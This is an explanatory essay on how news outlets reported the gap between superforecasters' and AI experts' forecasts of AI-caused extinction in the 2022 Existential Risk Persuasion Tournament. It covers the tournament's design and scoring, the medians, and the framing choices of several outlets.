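# Press coverage of the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts on extinction risk

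## Superforecasters, AI experts and three ways to report their disagreement

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which is associated with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran a forecasting contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked participants how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 0.38% among superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, and 3% among AI experts. According to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with FRI, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, only some of whom worked on AI. FRI published the results in July 2023.

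The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', a gap that *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes as roughly an order of magnitude. The difference is only 2.6 percentage points. One chance in 263 and one chance in 33 are both small, but both are alarming odds for an event that would kill everybody. A reporter can therefore quote the figures correctly and write that the best forecasters think the danger is tiny, that the people who ought to know can't agree, or that two informed groups argued for months and something kept them from agreeing. Which of these the evidence supports depends a good deal on what a superforecaster's track record measures.

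### What superforecasters are good at

In the 1980s Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed about basic features of the cold war. He began collecting political and economic predictions that he could later check, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tim Harford (2026) gives the book's popular summary, that the specialists were "barely more predictive than dart-throwing chimps".

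Tetlock objects to the stronger versions of this claim. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), he and his co-authors complain that reviewers of his book often exaggerated how badly the experts did. Specialists struggled to beat forecasters from other fields, and on some subjects, such as the turnover of leaders, they had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of past rates. The book did not show that chimps would have done as well. This matters when reporting the gap, because the chimp version makes the word "expert" count against the people who said 3%.

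Superforecasters came later, out of the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. The team won a geopolitical forecasting tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years of the tournament. Some participants consistently did better than others, which is hard to explain if success in this field is luck. Each year the project put its top performers in elite teams. If they had only been lucky, their results should then have fallen back towards the average. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, this did not happen in either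 of two consecutive years.

The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance of happening, and therefore a 25% chance of not happening, and it occurs, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. If it doesn't occur, the score is 1.125. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.5. Forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe, rather than understating or exaggerating it.

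Harford calls superforecasters' performance on a different index "a lot better than guesswork and a lot worse than omniscience". The index comes from ForecastBench, an FRI project, and gives 50 points for always answering 50-50 and 100 for being certain and right every time. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, and an ordinary human forecast scores 62.8.

### From one-year questions to 2100

The Brier score is of almost no use on the extinction question. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecast of 0.38% will score 0.00003 and a forecast of 3% will score 0.0018, both nearly perfect. If AI has killed everyone, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. The case for preferring either group therefore has to rest on how its members perform on other questions.

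Superforecasters' track record comes mostly from questions very different from extinction risk. AI Impacts, in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, notes that the intelligence tournament generally asked about events more than a month and less than a year away. The organisers also picked questions to which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, so the tournament barely tested whether forecasters could tell a 1 in 263 chance from a 1 in 33 chance.

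A formula from Tetlock and colleagues' long-range study helps show the gap between the two groups' forecasts. If an event has the same probability *f* every year, and the years are independent, its probability over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, for instance, compounds to 63.4% over a century. Applied in reverse to the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the formula converts the AI experts' 3% into about one chance in 2,600 a year, and the superforecasters' 0.38% into about one in 20,000. These yearly figures assume that the risk is spread evenly, which it may not be. A sensible forecaster asked only about next year would round both to zero.

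There are still reasons to think that some of the skill carries over. Mellers and colleagues found that the best forecasters were open-minded, good at spotting patterns and quick to revise, and none of these traits is useful only for short-range questions. Their trained forecasters also learned to start by asking how often similar things had happened before. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, so a forecaster who starts from the historical record starts with a probability close to zero. That may be healthy discipline or a blind spot, and a good score on elections and border clashes doesn't settle which.

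There is little direct evidence about long-range forecasts, and it slightly favours the specialists. Tetlock and colleagues checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The researchers acknowledge that the study had small samples, a crude measure of expertise and forecasters working in a hurry. They also suspect that experts may exaggerate the risks they study because they have career incentives to see them as high, which bears on the 3% estimate.

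When FRI announced the tournament's results, it was careful to credit superforecasters with accuracy "over short time horizons" and described both groups as having a distinctive claim to knowledge about the future. How the two groups compared on the tournament's own questions was unknown until 2025, when FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reported that they had been about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved.

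### How p(doom) reached the newspapers

By the time the results came out, journalists already had another kind of number to use, "p(doom)", which is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The term, which uses the notation of probability theory, seems to come from a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum for people interested in reasoning and the risks of AI. They and AI researchers used it as shorthand for over a decade.

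The term p(doom) spread in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and in early May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, left Google and began warning about AI. On 30 May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July, when the tournament's results came out, Australia's ABC News told readers that p(doom) had started as "a dark in-joke". In December Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* wrote about it under the headline "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric".

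Newsrooms were meanwhile working out how to cover a danger that experts disagreed about. In June the *Columbia Journalism Review* suggested that the debate itself was enough to make AI an existential question, and that reporters might have to get used to treating it as one.

A p(doom) is less precisely defined than a tournament forecast. It often has no date attached, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean extinction, a permanent loss of human power or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for estimating it. Estimates therefore vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99% with the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that the probability is effectively zero. Even the results of a survey with fixed wording can be reported in different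 ways. When researchers asked AI scientists in 2023 about the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a century, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%, because a minority of very high answers raised the mean.

A story that puts the superforecasters' 0.38% next to a famous scientist's p(doom) of 10% or 50% compares different events, and probably different dates. The tournament's own numbers are also easy to confuse. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a podcast interview, FRI's research director Karger gives 1% and 6% as the two groups' estimates of extinction from any cause, but later uses the same figures for AI.

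### Three readings of the gap

The first way to report the disagreement is as a sign that the risk is overblown. On this reading, the people with the best forecasting record put the risk near zero, and the experts are too close to their subject. This assumes that a good record on short-range questions carries over to forecasts about 2100, and a reporter who takes the reading seriously would defend that assumption.

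Another way to report the disagreement is to present the gap as proof that nobody knows, on the reasoning that if informed people differ eightfold, neither number deserves much weight. The gap alone is weak evidence for this, because both medians lie above zero and below 5%, a narrower range than "nobody knows" suggests. A better argument for the same conclusion is that probabilities of this kind mean little whoever supplies them, which would apply just as well if the two groups had agreed.

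The third way to report the gap is to try to explain it. The reporter asks which beliefs lead the two groups to such different answers, without assuming that the error is all on one side. Karger takes this approach in the podcast, saying that superforecasters may not know enough about the subject, or that experts may be biased towards seeing danger.

In practice a reader can tell the readings apart by a handful of signs.

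| Sign | Overblown | Nobody knows | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | Casts doubt on the alarm or on those raising it | Announces that experts are split | Asks why they differ |
| Number that comes first | 0.38%, with 3% as the exaggeration | Both at once, or a range from near 0% to 99% | Either, with the other close behind |
| Track record mentioned | The superforecasters', without its time limit | Neither group's, or the past failures of both | The superforecasters', with its time limit, and what the experts know |
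| Cause of the gap | Bias or self-interest among experts | None | At least one, with evidence |
| Last word | A sceptic about AI risk | Someone who doubts all such forecasts | Someone who studies the disagreement, or an open question |

The signs will sometimes conflict. Editors often write the headlines, so a patient account of the disagreement can run under a dismissive headline. Whether the story explains the gap and whose view it ends with are better guides than the headline or the order of the numbers, because they reflect how the writer interpreted the gap. A story that quotes only one group's figure doesn't interpret the gap at all, however confident its tone.

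The choice probably matters to readers. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, by Gustafson and Rice, covers 48 experiments on how people respond to uncertainty in science stories. Most of the harmful effects, such as lower credibility, occurred when the uncertainty was disagreement among scientists, which never had a positive effect. The findings suggest that reporting "experts are split" without explanation can reduce the audience's trust in both groups, though they don't make it wrong to report a disagreement.

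### What content analyses have counted

A search found no published content analysis of how the press reported the gap. The closest work is about AI risk in general, and *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes even the large-scale study of how people talk about AI as still a small field.

The broadest count comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The researchers collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and found 16,312 that described a negative effect. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of those, against 50.6% for societal risks such as job losses and deception. Outlets with a right-wing bias raised existential risk somewhat more often than left-wing ones, 9.1% against 6.8%. An AI model did the sorting, and in a test sample it put about 15% of items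 in a plainly wrong category. The collection also missed most articles behind paywalls, a serious gap for this subject. Above all, the researchers sorted articles by type of risk, not by whether they gave a probability, so the count can't show how often a number appeared or how reporters framed it. In a second study, of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same researchers remark that earlier analyses of AI news rarely focused on risk.

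Researchers at Manchester and Groningen read AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that reporting often reflected unease and uncertainty about where AI was going, whereas earlier critics had seen mostly hype. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) traces a shift towards warnings after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, along with more mentions of "AI risks" that don't specify the risk. Such vague coverage gives readers little context for a figure like 0.38%, which is meaningful only with a stated outcome and date.

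The closest study in subject is Horváthová's (2025) master's dissertation, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, which gathered 196 articles on AI as an existential risk from 33 British newspapers and analysed five of them closely. Most of the 196 mentioned the risk only in passing. Horváthová says she came to the project critical of apocalyptic coverage. Her sample runs from 30 November 2022 to 30 May 2023, ending just before FRI published the tournament's results.

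Without such a count, a history of this coverage has to rely on individual stories. The following sections discuss the stories that could be found and read in full or in substantial part. They are not a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate what percentage of the coverage interpreted the disagreement in a given way.

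## The 2022 tournament and what it found

Many of the stories in later sections rely on two medians from FRI's tournament, 0.38% and 3%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he and Tetlock applied in the summer of 2021 for money to run the tournament. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his estimates of the main risks to humanity. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within about a century at 10%, and many people cited the figure. But these were one person's estimates, and Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what a large group of informed people thought.

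### Who took part

FRI recruited experts by contacting organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and company research labs, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. Two analysts judged them on their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. FRI chose 80: 32 experts on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate, and 15 generalists who study long-run risks to humanity. The superforecasters came from the pool identified in Tetlock's earlier research. FRI approached many of them personally and also posted on the forum where they organise their work.

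Published accounts disagree about the size of the two groups. FRI's full report lists 80 experts, which leaves 89 superforecasters out of 169 participants. Hadshar's post reverses these figures, but its own results table shows 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI, which would be impossible if only 80 had taken part.

Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, so "experts say 3%" refers to the median of those 29 answers.

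Those 29 AI experts were not a random sample of AI researchers. About 42% of all the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as one of the gravest dangers to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Karger called the experts a convenience sample and said they were perhaps younger than the word "expert" suggests.

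The selection of participants may also have had the opposite effect, making the disagreement look smaller. Karger suggested that the most worried experts may have been too busy working to reduce the risks to spend four months forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so the superforecasters who did join may have been more worried than most.

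### From private forecasts to team debate

All participants had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe for 2030, 2050 and 2100. FRI counted AI as having caused extinction if it killed everyone or reduced the world's population below 5,000. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Participants also got a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions, on subjects such as the cost of the largest AI training run, and could answer more.

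Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up of either superforecasters or experts, with experts from all fields mixed together, and revised their forecasts. Next, FRI merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, and Karger estimated that they produced more than five million words.

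Hadshar summarises what the teams wrote about AI. The less worried participants argued that earlier predictions of advanced AI had failed, and that killing almost everyone would be extremely hard because millions of people live in remote places that an AI would have little reason to search. The more worried participants replied that recent progress had been faster than forecasters expected, that an AI could use engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons, and that it might have to succeed only once.

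The superforecasters and AI experts disagreed much more about the effects of AI progress than about its speed. Asked when an AI would have a long list of technical capabilities, the AI experts gave a median of 2046 and the superforecasters 2060. The AI experts put the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100 at 25%, while the superforecasters put it at 2% to 3%.

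### How FRI rewarded forecasts about 2100

FRI paid for persuasion as well as accuracy. Team members voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash. For the shorter-range questions, FRI set aside money for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. The scoring rule for these bonuses, like the Brier score, favours people who state the probability they believe.

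Because a bonus payable in 2100 would do little to motivate forecasters, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock and two co-authors, 2022) proposed testing how well they predict one another's judgments, a method called reciprocal scoring. In the tournament, each participant gave three numbers for a long-range question: their own probability and their predictions of the superforecasters' and experts' answers. FRI scored the two predictions against the groups' actual answers.

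The idea is that someone who has to predict a careful group's conclusion does best by studying the question carefully too. This works only if the group is well chosen. Karger pointed out that someone predicting a random New Yorker's views on a complicated subject might do best to answer 50%, whatever the truth.

Karger and his colleagues had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-range questions with checkable answers. They offered a third of the participants no reward, paid a third for accuracy, and paid a third for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid one. Nobody has been able to run the same test on questions about 2100.

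Newspapers reported the medians of participants' own probabilities, the only one of the three numbers that could not earn participants money. A journalist who writes that the superforecasters had money riding on 0.38% has therefore misunderstood the design. Hadshar's post calls the forecasts "incentivized", which is true only in the loose sense that people who had studied the question to predict others' answers would probably also give a more considered answer of their own.

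The reciprocal scores offer some support for the view that the gap reflects exaggeration. In both groups, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%. In the 2025 journal version of the report, FRI's researchers add that the people most convinced of AI risk expected other people's forecasts to be higher than they were.

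But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, and that the two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so they may have scored well because they already knew each other's views.

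### The medians

The last two columns of this table are calculated from the medians in Hadshar's post.

| AI risk | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.1 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 0.3 |
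| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 9.9 |

The multiple falls as the date gets later, while the difference in percentage points grows, so whether the groups disagree more about the near or distant future depends on which measure one uses. The post rounds the multiples for 2100 to "around 10 times" for extinction and "around four times" for catastrophe, so a newspaper that printed a slightly wrong multiple may have copied it accurately from the post.

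In the table, the superforecasters' figure for extinction by 2100 is 18% of their figure for catastrophe, and the experts' is 25% of theirs. Dividing medians gives only a rough estimate, but this suggests that the groups had fairly similar views on how likely an AI catastrophe would be to cause extinction. They differed mainly about whether a catastrophe would happen.

For extinction by 2100, FRI also had answers from other experts and from several hundred members of the public, whom it recruited online.

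| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) | 2% |
| From nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% (nuclear experts) | 2% |
| From any cause | 1% | 6% (experts in all fields) | 5% |

The superforecasters rated AI the most likely cause of extinction among the specific dangers on FRI's list, about five times as likely as nuclear war. They rated nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, at 4% compared with 2.13%. Stories that present the superforecasters as unworried about AI omit these rankings.

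It also leaves out how the two groups would have spent money. FRI asked both to divide an extra $10,000, and then the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both gave AI the largest share. When FRI asked how they would divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the risks, the superforecasters gave more to nuclear war than to AI in their final answer. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters thought AI was short of money at the time, even if nuclear war deserved more in total.

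Experts and superforecasters agreed on the risk of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, which both groups put at about 0.004%. Karger took this as evidence against the idea that experts are simply worse at judging small probabilities. People estimating the risk from AI have to rely on arguments because they have no long record to start from, as they do for asteroids.

The public's answers fell between those of the other two groups, and Karger at first wondered whether FRI could have just asked random people on the internet instead. FRI then went back to the same people, gave them the odds of several rare events for comparison, and asked again. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, and their median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. Some seem to have picked the lowest odds listed, because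 when FRI removed the rarest examples in a later survey, several people chose the lowest that remained.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had not tried this on superforecasters or experts when Karger was interviewed in 2024. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity in a comment on the institute's announcement of the results, predicted a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that the public's answer had dropped so far that even a much smaller effect would change the results completely.

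### Eight times as high, or 2.6 points apart

Reporters can make the groups sound irreconcilable by writing that AI experts think extinction is eight times as likely as superforecasters do, or close to agreement by writing that the two are less than three percentage points apart. A difference of that size might not be considered newsworthy in an opinion poll.

Stating the forecasts as odds changes the impression again. The experts' forecast becomes 1 in 33 and the superforecasters' 1 in 263. An American's lifetime risk of dying in a car accident, about 1 in 100, falls between the two, so both sound like risks that people actually face. The same forecasts can be stated just as accurately as a 97% and a 99.6% chance that AI will not wipe out humanity this century, and a story that opens with those figures will reassure nearly everyone.

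Karger thought the right way to compare forecasts depends on what they are for. A cost-benefit analysis multiplies the probability by the size of the loss, so the eightfold difference in probability becomes an eightfold difference in expected loss. With a world population of 8 billion, a 0.38% chance of extinction is equivalent to about 30 million expected deaths, and a 3% chance to 240 million. By contrast, forecasts of 50% and 60% are ten points apart but would lead to similar decisions.

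Percentage points matter more to someone who wants to keep a risk below a fixed limit. If a government tolerated at most a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, it would need to act if it accepted the experts' estimate of 12%, but not if it accepted the superforecasters' 2%.

The economist Matt Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to study whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the risks of dangerous technology. His results depended heavily on whether he used the superforecasters' numbers or the experts'. Karger thought people should be less confident in any conclusion that changes with the choice of group.

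The disagreements can also rank differently depending on whether they are measured by ratio or by difference. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in its announcement that the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. On extinction by 2100, the difference is much larger for AI, at 2.6 points against about 0.5 for nuclear war. But the nuclear experts' figure is 7.4 times the superforecasters', almost the same multiple as for AI. A headline saying that AI divides the groups more than any other danger would need to specify percentage points, a detail that editors often cut.

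### The spread within each group

Answers differed far more within each group than the medians did between groups. Some superforecasters put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero. Among the rest, the highest answer in FRI's published data is about 100 billion times the lowest. At least one superforecaster in ten gave a probability below 1 in 5 million. Most of the AI experts' answers ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, but two were far lower. The 15 generalists' answers were closer together but still differed by a factor of ten or more.

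This spread is better evidence that nobody knows the risk than the gap between the medians is, though its importance is easy to overstate. The difference between one in a million and one in a trillion widens the spread enormously, but the people who gave those answers agree that AI won't cause extinction this century. The spread among the AI experts is harder to dismiss because it runs from a small risk to near-certain extinction.

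FRI's report gives a 95% confidence interval for each median. As one reader pointed out under FRI's announcement, these intervals measure how precisely the sample estimates the group's median. They don't measure how unsure the forecasters were. The intervals look narrow, and for extinction from any cause, the top of the superforecasters' interval is only about twice the bottom. A reporter who quoted that interval as the range of the risk would be badly wrong.

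### Few minds changed

FRI had hoped that debate would bring the groups closer to agreement. In the private forecasts at the start, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.5% and the AI experts' was 6%. By the end, these had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. The difference roughly halved, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the experts' median went from 12 times the superforecasters' to about 8 times.

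The experts lowered their forecasts towards those of the superforecasters, who also lowered theirs instead of moving towards the experts. Karger said that the narrowing of the gap was statistically significant by the usual test if the forecasts were treated as independent, but they weren't, since participants had spent months talking in teams. News during the tournament may also have changed people's forecasts. Karger described persuasion overall as "largely a wash".

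Many participants also dropped out, including 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts, according to a comment under FRI's announcement. That would mean about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished. The final medians for AI include 88 superforecasters, so they must contain the last answers of some who had already left. Karger called the dropouts a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds, because more of the experts might have changed their forecasts if they had stayed. He thought the dropouts mattered much less for the medians themselves, since those who stayed hardly changed their forecasts either.

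Debate may have failed because participants were stubborn, or because their beliefs were too deep for a few months of argument to change. Karger leaned towards the second explanation. He also wondered whether FRI had asked about the wrong thing, because people whose estimates of a risk differ tenfold may still want the same policies.

### Stated limits and participants' complaints

FRI's researchers acknowledged that the numbers support few conclusions. Hadshar mentions the thin record of long-range forecasting and the lack of much evidence that people who predict others well also predict the distant future well. FRI later scored the short-range questions, but the results did not settle which group to believe about extinction, because short-run accuracy had no correlation with beliefs about existential risk, as FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports.

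Karger also warned against assuming that the true risk lies between 0.38% and 3%, since both estimates could be too high or both too low. Very small probabilities are hard to check even on short-range questions, because a forecaster who gives 1% to a one-in-a-billion event will almost always look as good as one who gives the correct probability.

The forecasts were also old by the time journalists saw them. Participants made their last changes by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Stories from the summer of 2023 about what superforecasters think of AI therefore describe views they held before most of the public had used a chatbot.

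After publication, participants also raised complaints, and some doubted their colleagues' qualifications. One man wrote that FRI had counted him as a superforecaster when he wasn't one, that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and that a teammate had ruled out human extinction unless God decided on it. Another recalled people giving a higher probability for an event by 2030 than for the same event by 2050, which is logically inconsistent.

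Participants on both sides complained that others knew too little about AI. A superforecaster who was worried about AI wrote that many others had dismissed recent progress as more hype, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. A less worried participant thought most of the more worried ones had only a surface understanding of machine learning. If both are right, the debate was partly between people who didn't know the subject well, and a newspaper's contrast between good forecasters and knowledgeable experts oversimplifies it.

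Others blamed the format. The worried superforecaster said the organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions, but he would have preferred to focus on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might pass human ability. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on one pandemic forecast. He said he often waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten his reasoning. Another doubted that anyone settles such complicated questions in comment threads and had wanted to arrange calls.

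Another criticism is that the reading material may have influenced the forecasts. FRI gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. If people stay close to numbers they have just read, the list could have pulled the forecasts towards 5%. It might have affected the experts more than superforecasters trained to resist this effect. FRI has not published a test of this. The experts' 6% in the private first round is consistent with such an effect, but they could also have held that view for years.

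Karger accepted part of the criticism. He had read the discussions as they happened, and some were excellent while others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He couldn't say how many were good or bad. But he said critics can always argue that a study's participants should have thought for longer, and he believed this study had got more engagement from experts and superforecasters than any earlier study of these risks. If FRI ran the tournament again, he would ask fewer questions, recruit experts from a clearly defined population and give the debates more structure. FRI had by then held a longer, more focused debate in a follow-up study on AI alone.

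## 2023: the first reports of the tournament

The Economist and Vox both reported the tournament's results on 10 July 2023, six weeks after AI scientists and executives had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. FRI's tournament supplied probability estimates, which their statement had not included. Public interest in the subject was unusually high at the time. In an essay in Salon (2023) that October, a writer who had studied the history of ideas about human extinction said that people had never discussed the possibility so widely, and that two centuries earlier nearly everyone in the Western world would have thought it impossible.

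FRI's full report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), presented the disagreement as a puzzle. In the abstract, Karger and his co-authors asked why each group was so unmoved by the other's estimates of AI risk, and why people with a financial incentive to persuade each other had failed to converge after months of debate. Journalists who read the abstract therefore encountered the third reading from the start.

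### Any cause or AI alone

The summary in the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement first gave the median forecasts for extinction from any cause, 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, and for a catastrophe from any cause, 20% and 9%. It then said that the groups disagreed most about AI, but didn't give the AI figures. Reporters who wanted the medians for extinction from AI, 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, had to find them in a report of about 750 pages.

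Dylan Matthews of Vox followed the same order in *An unusual way to figure out if humanity is toast* (2023). He opened with the figures for all causes, which he called "astonishingly large risks". For extinction from AI, he later gave the AI experts' 3% and other experts' 2%, but never the superforecasters' 0.38%. Readers could easily have compared the 3% with the superforecasters' 1% for all causes and concluded that the two groups differed threefold about AI, when they differed eightfold.

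Luckbox, a magazine about probability and investing, made the figure for extinction from any cause sound comforting. Melton's article, *Phew! The Odds of Human Extinction by 2100 Do Not Exceed 6%!*, treats the experts' median as an upper limit. But up to half of a group can give answers above its median, and Matthews reported that the most worried third of participants had a median of 11% for AI alone. Melton did say that readers might find the results reassuring or terrifying, depending on how pessimistic they were. His headline makes the risk sound overblown, but it uses the figure from the experts, the more worried group, which is about one chance in 17 of extinction, and doesn't rely on the superforecasters' record.

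A more serious mistake is to present 6% and 1% as estimates of the risk from AI. As Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, these figures covered extinction "from any source". The mistake doubles the experts' estimate of AI risk and multiplies the superforecasters' by 2.6. It also widens the difference between the groups from 2.6 percentage points to 5 and lowers the ratio from about 8 to 6.

The mistake also confuses two groups of experts, because the 6% comes from experts in all fields and the 3% from AI experts alone. Readers can't work out the AI figure by subtracting the other risks from the total, since the medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for all of them. The simplest check is to compare a story's numbers with the four pairs that FRI published for 2100.

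| Experts | Superforecasters | Outcome by 2100 | Experts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1% | Extinction from any cause | All fields |
| 3% | 0.38% | Extinction caused by AI | AI only |
| 20% | 9% | Catastrophe from any cause | All fields |
| 12% | 2.13% | Catastrophe caused by AI | AI only |

A figure of 2% is especially easy to misread because it could be the superforecasters' rounded estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, or the median estimate for extinction from AI given by either the public or experts in other fields.

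### The word "optimistic"

In the subheading of *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, The Economist wrote that superforecasters "are more optimistic about the future than AI experts". Matthews and Melton also called the superforecasters more optimistic. Freethink wrote more neutrally in its headline that the two groups "disagree on the odds". Big Think republished Freethink's story.

The word "optimistic" suggests that the two groups differed in temperament, though they may instead have relied on different information. Some of the tournament's results fit a difference in temperament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks, as one would expect if some people see the world as more dangerous. But the two groups gave almost the same estimate for extinction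 from natural causes such as asteroids. If the experts were more pessimistic in general, their estimate for natural causes should have been higher too.

The Economist opened its story with the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1945 offered his colleagues a bet on whether the first nuclear test would set fire to the atmosphere. Another physicist, Hans Bethe, had already calculated that this was almost certainly impossible. The comparison is limited because nobody can do a similar calculation for AI. The story then called AI the newest doomsday threat and quoted the May statement. Only subscribers could read the rest, so other readers learned that superforecasters were more optimistic, but not by how much or why. The free part compared the groups without interpreting the gap, so it fits none of the three readings.

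Some of the missing detail appeared on Digital Watch, a website that follows digital policy, which summarised the Economist's article in a few sentences under a new title, *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* The summary correctly gives the Economist's figures for AI. Superforecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 2.1% and of extinction at 0.38%, while AI experts put them at 12% and 3%.

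The new title replaced a comparison with a question, which makes this the shortest example of the puzzle reading. The summary gives a thin answer to that question. According to it, superforecasters accepted that AI could make other dangers worse but were less sure about the risks specific to AI. The groups also disagreed about how society would respond to AI and how far human intelligence limits people's ability to deal with risks. The summary doesn't specify which group held which view, so a reader can't work out how these differences would raise or lower a forecast. It also leaves out the time limit on the superforecasters' record and doesn't mention that they made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out.

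### Vox looks for the cause

Matthews examined causes in much more depth, but they were the causes of a different disagreement, between the participants most and least worried about AI. FRI had also divided all the participants, superforecasters and experts together, into thirds by how worried they were. The most worried third gave a median of 11% for extinction, and the least worried third gave 0.115%. Matthews called the second figure a hundred times lower, which is roughly right (the ratio is about 96).

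That ratio can't be compared with the eightfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters, because it compares the third of participants who gave the highest answers with the third who gave the lowest. Those groups will always differ unless everyone agrees, while groups sorted by background, such as experts and superforecasters, might not. Matthews's explanation is therefore mainly about why some people worry more than others. It applies to the eightfold gap only to the extent that the worried participants were experts and the unworried ones were superforecasters.

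According to FRI's report, which he quoted, the two camps disagreed about which side had the burden of proof. The less worried thought that a claim of catastrophe was extraordinary and needed extraordinary evidence. The more worried usually started by believing that a more intelligent species or civilisation will overpower its competitors, and they wanted sceptics to show why AI would be an exception. People who start from these different positions can agree about every recent advance in AI and still reach very different probabilities.

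Karger told Matthews that worried participants had also said they were deferring to the work of Toby Ord and of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had studied when powerful AI might arrive. Forecasters who rely on the same two researchers provide less independent evidence than an equal number who work through the problem separately.

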